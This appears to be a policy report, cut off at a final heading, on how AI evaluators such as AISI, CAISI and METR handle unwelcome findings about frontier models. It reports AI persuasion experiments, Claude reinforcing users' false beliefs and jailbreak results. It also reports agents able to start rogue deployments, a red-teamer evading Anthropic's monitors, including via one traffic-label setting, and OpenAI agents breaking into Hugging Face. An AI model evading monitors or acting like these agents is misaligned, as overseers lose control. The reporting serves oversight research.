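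In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled people in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still beat them by 4.6 points. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, the AI still led by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person.

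In another of the experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers each asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7p and Claude by about 21p.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or any effect on donations.

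The paper names all the models in this study, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and identifies Claude Opus 4.6 as the most consistently persuasive. It is less direct about accuracy, mentioning in the main text that some models were far less accurate than the human persuaders but giving the details in an appendix. The researchers have released the data needed to reproduce their results, so the paper softens this finding mildly at most.

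AISI paid for the 2026 study, its research assurance board approved it, and five of the eight authors are affiliated with the institute. AISI also promoted the 2025 study on its website, in *How do AI models persuade?*, on the day *Science* published the study. So an institute that relies on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for unreleased models has publicly supported research showing that their products can change people's political views. OpenAI kept giving AISI models after the *Science* paper, including GPT-6 Astra before its release.

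These findings may not have been very unwelcome to developers, though, because the researchers had told the chatbots to argue for a position. A developer can reply that the experiments show what a political campaign could do with its product, and that ordinary users are in a different situation. A finding that a chatbot shifted its users' opinions when nobody had asked it to persuade them would be more damaging. AISI's openness about persuasion is better evidence than its report on misbehaving agents that it is candid about AI's influence on people, but it doesn't show whether AISI would publish this most awkward kind of result.

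AISI also controls data of its own. Under its policy, the researchers cannot share most of the transcripts from the 2026 experiments, and they have released 24 examples. They say that transcripts often contain personal data and could be used to train more persuasive models. Both reasons are plausible, but outsiders who want to read the rest depend on AISI much as AISI depends on developers.

### Emotional reliance and anonymous models in the Trends Report

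The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its findings on emotional reliance in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. AISI also studied a Reddit forum for users of CharacterAI, which offers chatbot companions. During one outage, people posted at more than 30 times the usual rate. Many described anxiety, restlessness or disrupted sleep, which AISI compared to symptoms of withdrawal.

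AISI could do all this without a developer's help, but the methods limit what it learned. People who post during an outage are probably more attached to their chatbot than those who wait for it to come back. AISI says it has also run large randomised trials, which would be better evidence of cause and effect, but the report doesn't include their results. The omission isn't necessarily suspicious, since AISI's persuasion research also appeared in separate papers.

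The report does not name the models or companies in its results. AISI explains that it wanted to show broad trends, not compare particular models or developers. For persuasion, though, readers can identify the models from a paper that AISI refers them to. One chart in the report shows that Models A and C, the most persuasive, became much less accurate when told to supply a lot of information, while Model B was less affected. The paper, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, describes the same comparison and names the models. Models A and C are the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and Model B is the older GPT-4o. All three are OpenAI models.

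But the text of the anonymous version does not mention that OpenAI's update made GPT-4o more persuasive and less accurate, the result a customer or regulator could most easily have raised with the company. Omitting names is a greater loss when outsiders cannot repeat the tests. No public paper shows which systems were broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks and which took experts many hours to break.

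AISI made a few exceptions to its policy. It credits OpenAI and Anthropic by name for techniques that have improved safeguards, and it names CharacterAI in the passage about withdrawal. Narayan listed OpenAI and Anthropic, but not CharacterAI, among the companies giving AISI unreleased models. These exceptions are what one would expect if AISI wanted to keep its partners' goodwill.

There are more innocent explanations. The techniques have published names, and the forum is hard to describe properly without saying whose users it served. The policy also conceals results that favour developers, because readers can't tell which company's safeguards withstood more than seven hours of expert work. And AISI did not consistently tone down its findings. It exaggerated one in a way that does not help developers, writing that persuasiveness increases with size among closed commercial models as well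 as open ones, whereas the 2025 preprint found no reliable increase among models that their developers had post-trained.

On balance, a general decision not to rank companies explains the anonymity better than fear about any single result. The relationship with developers may have influenced that decision. The UK government says it will use the report to guide its collaboration with them, and ranking them would make collaboration harder.

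### What a model cannot reveal before release

Before a model is released, there is no record of how the public uses it. Testers can recruit volunteers, give them a topic and measure the effect of a conversation, but they cannot observe who will turn to the model after a break-up, how often they will come back, or which friends they will stop calling. These habits take far longer to form than pre-deployment testing lasts.

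A related problem is that experiments on released models measure the effect of one conversation, while the effect on a country depends on how many such conversations people have. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues themselves note that exposure to persuasive material tends to vary much more than its persuasiveness does, and that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations with AI have a cumulative effect. The 1.9 points that remained after several months might not matter much if people argue about politics with a chatbot once a year, but could matter a great deal if they do it every week and the effects add up. A developer can look up how often its users discuss politics, while AISI has to ask a sample of people and rely on their memories.

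Logs rarely show what a user believed before a conversation or did afterwards. The most informative study would follow consenting users for a year, combining their conversations with regular surveys of their opinions and habits. Researchers could ask people to donate their chat histories, but volunteers may differ from everyone else, and a few thousand would be too few to study rare problems. A representative sample of chatbot conversations has to come from the developer unless researchers gain a legal right to the data, like the one they have in Europe for large online platforms.

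### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

Anthropic has published one study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic and two at outside research institutions. The researchers analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could disempower the user, meaning that it could give the user false beliefs about reality, replace the user's moral judgments with the AI's, or lead to actions that did not reflect the user's values.

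Claude models screened the 1.5 million conversations, and no person read them all. A small model first removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe" for each kind of disempowerment. The same model then summarized what had happened, and software grouped similar summaries so the researchers could describe common patterns without exposing anyone's messages.

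In some of the worst cases, Claude told users they were right to believe that colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote romantic messages for users word for word and told them when to send them. Some users came back to say they regretted sending the messages and that the words had not felt like their own.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. Users had apparently adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and taken actions at odds with their own values in 0.018%. The researchers regard these as minimum figures, because users who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

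About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to disempower the user. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The abstract gives the rate for severe cases and mentions that rates are much higher in personal matters, but the 8% figure appears only later in the paper.

Two other results are more awkward for Anthropic. In conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The increase coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers could not establish the cause, partly because the people who leave feedback may have changed. Users also gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. If people like being told they are right, training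 models on users' approval may make the problem worse, and fixing it may make the product less popular.

These rates are also too low for outside experiments to replace logs. At the rates found among Claude's users, the 18,978 conversations in the 2026 persuasion study would have included about 14 severe risks of false beliefs and about three cases of people acting against their own values. Even these estimates are too high, because a paid volunteer discussing a set topic with a stranger is unlikely to ask for help with a break-up.

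Outsiders can check part of the study. Sharma and colleagues published the instructions they gave the models, so other researchers can examine the definitions and try the same method on conversations obtained elsewhere. The margins of error for the two kinds of actual harm are also about what would be expected from 1.5 million conversations.

The accuracy of the ratings is harder to judge. The researchers report that more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one step of a human's rating. This is a lenient test on a four-step scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one step on every conversation except the severe ones. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well Claude recognised severe cases, which matter most. The initial filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have passed on for rating, so the true rates may be higher.

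Without the conversations, nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the sample was random, that the week was typical or that a different model would have given similar ratings. The results also don't show whether other chatbots are better or worse. The paper notes that ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users, and applying the same method to their conversations would require OpenAI's logs.

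Anthropic deserves credit for allowing unflattering results about its product to be published. However, this is one study, and the company decided who could work with the data. The study shows that a developer can publish an unwelcome finding about human influence, but readers can't tell from it how many such findings Anthropic has made.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. The magazine cited four anonymous people familiar with the matter, who said the change had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team.

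One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025 and later joined METR. He wrote in an internal message that the team was in effect acting as OpenAI's advocacy arm, Gizmodo reported. Other sources told WIRED that the company preferred positive results, such as an estimate that its AI saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day, over research on job losses, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

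OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope. In the statement quoted in Briefly's summary of the WIRED story, the company said the team rigorously analyzed how AI was shaping the economy, including its disruptive effects. Briefly also quotes an internal memo, whose writer argued that OpenAI should still talk about "hard subjects". But the writer added that because the company puts AI into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes and "build the solutions".

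The memo might mean that researchers should publish a problem together with a possible remedy, which is reasonable. It might also mean that they can't publish a problem until it has a remedy, which could take a long time for mass unemployment.

An earlier complaint came from Miles Brundage, the first author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for advanced AI until October 2024. When he left, he said it had become hard for him to publish on all the topics important to him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team and moving its economic researchers under the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji.

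These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, because several people described the same problem and at least two apparently gave up their positions over it. But the public evidence includes no draft that OpenAI blocked or result that it softened. People could also leave because they disagree about what a research team is for, even if no finding was suppressed. The research concerned jobs, which affect people's influence over society only indirectly, so the dispute is not evidence that OpenAI held back research on persuasion or emotional reliance.

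It does show what can happen when the organisation that holds the data also employs the researchers. They need the company's approval to publish and cannot keep the data if they resign.

### Findings deterred and findings nobody outside could make

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) maps what developers and outsiders evaluate and where the gaps are. It can show that a subject is missing, but the reason depends partly on who had the data to study it.

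| Question | What researchers need | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Can a chatbot change people's minds when someone tells it to? | A released model and paid volunteers | Anyone with enough money |
| How many people say they rely on AI for emotional support? | A survey | Anyone with enough money |
| How often do ordinary conversations mislead users or make decisions for them? | A large random sample of logs | The developer, and researchers it admits |
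| Do people change their opinions or habits over a year of use? | Logs combined with repeated surveys | Mainly the developer, with users' consent |
| Which change in training made a model more persuasive? | Training records and earlier versions of the model | The developer, and researchers it admits |

AISI could produce unwelcome findings on the questions that anyone can study, and it published several. If it had withheld them, fear of losing access would have been a serious explanation. AISI has nothing to report on the questions that require logs, so its silence on those would be expected even if it had no such fear.

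The two explanations can overlap. An evaluator that wants to stay on good terms with a developer may decide not to ask for logs, and a developer can refuse such a request without much risk. When Anthropic did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1, journalists noticed because the model had been released. A refusal to share conversation data isn't tied to a release that would draw attention to it, and developers can usually make a legitimate argument about users' privacy. Outsiders could tell the two explanations apart if evaluators published their data requests and the answers they received. If an evaluator had never requested usage data, that would suggest it had limited itself, while refusals would put the responsibility on the developers.

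This also affects the British debate about a legal right to test. If a law gave AISI access to every new model before release, AISI still couldn't use that access to find out how many people let a chatbot make their decisions for them. The law would also have to cover records of how people use the models after release.

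## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: what it tests and what it publishes

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also tests models by voluntary agreement with the main developers, but it publishes much less about them. Since it replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, its evaluation reports have all been about Chinese models. The evidence points more to government instructions as the reason than to American developers giving access on condition that CAISI doesn't publish its findings. The US government told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models and later reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings.

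### The agreements

The US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft, and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers let CAISI test models before release and often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and some testing can happen in classified environments.

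In return, CAISI shares information that helps developers improve their products. The government gets a clearer picture of what AI can do and how American companies compare with foreign ones. In its announcement, NIST does not promise to make any results public. The announcement also includes no terms on publication, so it leaves unclear how much control developers have over CAISI's reports and whether the renegotiation changed this.

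### What CAISI has published

By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST lists two pre-deployment tests conducted jointly with the UK in 2024. The models in those tests presumably came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the only developers with announced agreements at the time.

The reports on Chinese models began in September 2025 with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents based on it were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American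 AI dominates".

Later reports were more favorable to Chinese developers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, published in December 2025, found that Moonshot AI's model was the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published on 1 May 2026, found that the model was about eight months behind the frontier but cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

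NIST published two more reports in July. *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) when it came out. It also seemed harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report with AISI, found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

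| Evaluation reports published | Developers with an announced agreement | American developers without one | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, as the US AI Safety Institute | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 to May 2026 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| July 2026 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Five reports had appeared by the time CAISI announced its 40 evaluations. But NIST seems to have counted only evaluations under the agreements, which would exclude those of the Chinese models. In that case, fewer than 5% of those evaluations led to a public report.

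CAISI publishes some results for American models because it uses them as a standard of comparison. The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro names GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and gives their scores, which are mostly favorable. The text of the Kimi K3 report states that the most capable closed models completed the simulated attack in six or seven of ten attempts, without naming the models.

### Does cooperation buy silence?

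The table shows that CAISI published reports on the Chinese developers but not on the developers that gave it access after June 2025. This fits the idea that voluntary access discourages CAISI from publishing findings developers do not want. But the comparison cannot show whether the Chinese developers were treated differently because of their nationality or because they had no agreement with CAISI.

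The American developers Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI are a better test because they had no announced agreement with CAISI until May 2026. CAISI could have tested their released products as a customer, but it published no report on any of them. Agreements therefore can't fully explain the lack of reports, although CAISI may have published nothing because it hoped to sign agreements with these developers. The two reports from 2024 also show that an agreement did not always prevent publication.

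Britain's AISI depends on the goodwill of OpenAI and Anthropic at least as much as CAISI does, yet it named their models in its August report on unsanctioned actions. If these companies made silence a condition of access, AISI should have been silent too. They may have negotiated stricter terms with CAISI, but a simpler explanation for CAISI's silence is that the two governments have different policies.

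The American policy is partly public. NIST says that President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, and it mentions no such instruction for American models. This is the best-documented reason for the imbalance in published evaluations.

The need to keep some results secret for security reasons explains less of the imbalance. Some results would help attackers, and some tests may be classified. But CAISI published how far Kimi K3 got in a simulated attack and reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting one. A similar summary for a named American model would reveal little more about how to carry out an attack. CAISI's national-security mandate doesn't explain the imbalance either, because the mandate determines which subjects CAISI tests, and CAISI tests American models on the same subjects.

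Limited capacity probably partly explains what CAISI publishes. It has $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. But a staff shortage alone would not lead CAISI to write only about Chinese models.

In June 2026 the government reportedly went further and told CAISI to "cease the publication of its findings" (Budd (2026)). Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the reports and asked for publication to resume. One was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office asked developers in September to make British testers wait. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) named Cairncross among the officials behind the instruction and described it as a pause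 while the government put a new executive order into effect. The Standing, an online tracker, is not fully reliable on this subject. It reported that CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations, but NIST had said only that CAISI had completed them.

The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out after that instruction, so it either had exceptions or did not take full effect immediately. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research. The center had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that officials might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry, but the story gives no example.

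CAISI is probably at greater risk from its own government than from developers. In April its new director, Collin Burns, lost his post after four days. In a letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote that many people believed the reason was the administration's hostility to Burns's former employer (Khanna, 2026). Burns's successor resigned after a few months.

Developers would find it risky to refuse CAISI access. When Lutnick barred foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, partly because of a disagreement over a suspected jailbreak, Anthropic cut off every customer to ensure compliance. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the directive shows the government can command what companies now offer voluntarily. Companies also have a commercial reason to cooperate, since good relations with Washington can lead to government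 contracts.

Fear of losing access is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for CAISI's silence. An administration that wants American AI to dominate has its own reasons not to publicise the flaws of American products, and developers may benefit from that silence anyway. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, points out that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government rather than as an independent evaluator. A body with that role could keep unfavourable findings private even if no developer threatened to withhold a model.

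### The executive order and the unpublished framework

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Department of Commerce, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

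Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and they help the government choose those partners. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by the lobbying firm BGR. The preview is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. The May draft did too, although some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines (Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

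The order subjects the government's access to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. It lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not provide for public reports. An unwelcome finding from one of these previews could therefore stay private because of the rules, even if the evaluator was not worried about losing access to the next model.

A separate document, the framework, was supposed to set out how the previews would work. On 3 August an official told Axios it was complete. The order had not classified the framework, but the official said unclassified status did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The next day, at a White House meeting, officials told the companies that the framework would stay private. The White House did not answer when Semafor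 asked why.

The companies subject to review knew much more than the public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that those at the August meeting saw the final version but could not scan or photograph it, and that this version included no process for reporting incidents publicly.

People familiar with the framework told reporters that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. They said it excludes open-weight models. Officials from several parts of government carry out the review, and companies are expected to submit models that are nearly ready for release (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

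Critics with very different views on regulation objected to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling" and said the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, said a rulebook that only technology companies could read would not work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worries about burdensome regulation, saw the start of "de facto licensing". Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer models the government had approved. Semafor also reported that people in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

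Londoño (2026) makes the fullest objection in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute. He argues that an evaluation is meant to give the public a second opinion on a developer's claims. If the public cannot see the criteria or the results, it cannot tell whether a model passed on its merits or because of its developer's political connections. Londoño accepts that officials should withhold details that would help attackers, but thinks specific restrictions are enough to do this.

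The secrecy goes further than security requires. There is a good case for hiding the test questions, because developers could train their models on them. That argument does not apply to the definition of a covered model or to the rules on what happens to the results.

### Whether CAISI tests human influence

CAISI has tested something close to AI's influence on people, but only out of concern about foreign propaganda. Under the AI Action Plan, it is meant to assess "malign foreign influence" from the use of adversaries' AI systems. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese and 7% when they were in English.

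These tests measure what a model writes, not whether anyone believes it. They also can't detect an American model that pushes its users towards some other political view. None of CAISI's published evaluations measures persuasion, emotional reliance or whether people stop making their own decisions. The new framework is no broader, since its tests assess hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

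Even the propaganda tests seem to have stopped. NIST's summaries of the three evaluations published in 2026 do not mention them, and in August Khanna asked Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. This fits poorly with the idea that politics alone decides what CAISI publishes, because a government that wanted to discredit Chinese AI would have good reason to continue these tests.

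Human oversight is closer to the center's work. The center has published results on agent hijacking, in which an attacker turns an agent against its user. In October 2026 it helped write voluntary guidance for developers on agents that act without instruction and undermine the controls meant to preserve human oversight (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). The guidance recommends that developers confirm they have contained such an agent before it resumes work, and that they notify the government. It includes no test results, so the public cannot learn from it which developers' agents have misbehaved.

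## METR and assessors inside AI companies: who controls publication

Outsiders can only infer from the published record whether wanting to keep access affected what AISI and CAISI reported. METR, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI systems, was more open in May 2026, when it said that its need for good working relationships with developers had influenced how it handled a report on four of them. The influence it described was small, and METR still reached an uncomfortable conclusion about all four.

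That autumn, control of publication became a public dispute. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access closer to an employee's. The dispute concerned two rights a developer might want: redaction, which lets it remove specified confidential or dangerous details from a report, and editorial control, which lets it change or block the evaluator's conclusions.

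### The terms of METR's Frontier Risk Report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning the models write before answering, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored its agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that these agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

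METR first wrote a private report for each company. The public cannot compare these reports with the one METR published, although that comparison would be the best way to find out whether METR softened anything.

Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. It could ask METR to remove a fact or to report it without naming the company. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. It also says that, apart from the exceptions it marked, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR's judgment can therefore assume that the overall conclusion reflects what it saw, but they can't infer anything from a missing detail. If the report doesn't mention how often a company's monitors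 fail, METR may have had no data, or the company may have removed the figure.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, so readers can treat its conclusions as METR's own. METR sent them a courtesy draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response, to correct facts or add information.

METR called this an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval. But such an arrangement still applied in June, when METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A note at the top explained that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post because METR had received sensitive information (METR (2026)). OpenAI therefore had editorial control over this report, though it had none over METR's report in May, so readers cannot tell from METR's name alone who controlled the text.

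The companies' right to withdraw silently limits what readers can infer more than any other term. Until a company approved the release of any non-public information, it could leave the project for any reason without public notice. A company would have had the strongest motive to leave just after reading an alarming private report. Suppose that two of ten companies had poorly controlled agents and one of those two left. Readers would see one bad case among nine companies and would not know that a tenth had taken part. There is no evidence that any company left METR's project, but the public would not have been notified if one had. The report therefore supports stronger conclusions about the four companies that stayed than about the industry.

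### What METR admits about its relationships with developers

METR said its reliance on strong relationships with companies influenced both the project's design, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions. For example, it had "a relatively high bar" for challenging redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

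Here an evaluator says that its dependence on developers affected what it published, and the AISI and CAISI cases include no such testimony. It is still limited evidence of deterrence. METR's wording is narrower than the reading of one commenter, who took the post as an admission that METR had dropped unflattering claims to preserve its relationships. A fully independent evaluator would also drop a claim it couldn't defend, so the important question is whether METR would have dropped an equally weak claim that flattered a company. METR doesn't discuss this.

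Readers probably lost more from the decision to avoid comparisons. A regulator would want to know which company's agents are hardest to stop, and METR had unusually good evidence on this. AISI made a similar choice when it left model names out of its trends report.

The pressure on METR seems to come from its need for access to models rather than from fees. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and its *Progress Report* (2026) credits "generous support from donors" for its recent hiring. With that much money, METR can presumably do without payments from developers, but it still depends on them for access to unreleased models.

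Developers have also kept working with METR after it criticised them. Early in 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played a rogue agent and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one especially embarrassing flaw that METR published. An agent could escape monitoring entirely by changing a single setting that labelled where its traffic came from.

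Anthropic later let METR test Claude Opus 5.5 before release, and METR reviewed parts of the company's August risk report in October and November. This suggests a developer will tolerate an unwelcome finding about human oversight, at least when the evaluator reports it privately first and the developer can fix the flaw.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher did the work, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI had planned for them to spend two days on site, but they spent six, over three visits.

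Reuters reported that the investigators had noticed gaps in the data, and that OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If the work had ended after two days as planned, they would have had to rely on the incomplete set. OpenAI deserves some credit for extending the investigation, but the company could have refused.

Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' results were often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. Because of these limits, the report is better evidence of the misconduct it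 describes than of the absence of other misconduct.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR and Redwood also revised the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed and that they stood by their findings.

Reuters reported that the evaluators also admitted that, when they drafted, edited and redacted the report, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents. This is close to the "implicit pressure" that Brundage and colleagues described without documentary evidence. Here the evaluators confirmed it, though they were worried about discouraging developers in general and did not mention losing their own access.

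The report was still damaging to OpenAI. It showed the public how large the attack had been and how badly the agents had behaved, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wanting to keep developers cooperative may have affected how METR and Redwood presented their findings, but they did publish them.

### The promise of publication "without editorial control"

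On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host an outside review team with ongoing access. According to Charnock and colleagues, he offered its members desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They would have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

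Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access". The company later added that evaluators should have "editorial independence". *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors also included time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is sensible for a security hole that an attacker could use, but less so for a finding about human influence.

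Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed, according to one person.

Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, that it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

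The claim about strict control comes from anonymous sources, but Anthropic confirmed that it wanted to approve new evaluators' reports. That is editorial control, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. Anthropic argues that inexperienced evaluators may misunderstand its systems. If Anthropic could only correct factual errors, that would resolve most misunderstandings without letting it block a conclusion. The rule also gives new evaluators an incentive to be agreeable, because they have to gain Anthropic's trust before they can publish freely.

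The rule could matter soon because Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and was still working out what Faculty could report. Kalkar and colleagues warn that a conflict of interest can arise when a developer commissions and pays for an evaluation. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to the September promise, since METR has employee-like access and will publish its results.

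The companies do have secrets to protect. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams at work. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Sharing documents with an evaluator also carries legal risks, because a court might order the evaluator to hand them over. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November over dozens of incidents that the state's attorney general described as showing a "loss of control".

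As one proposed protection, the companies discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would make evaluators more dependent on the developer they work with. If OpenAI stopped cooperating with METR now, METR could still study Anthropic's models. An evaluator limited to one developer would lose all its access to unreleased models if that developer turned it away.

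Evaluators had published their own conditions in September, in a letter that called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

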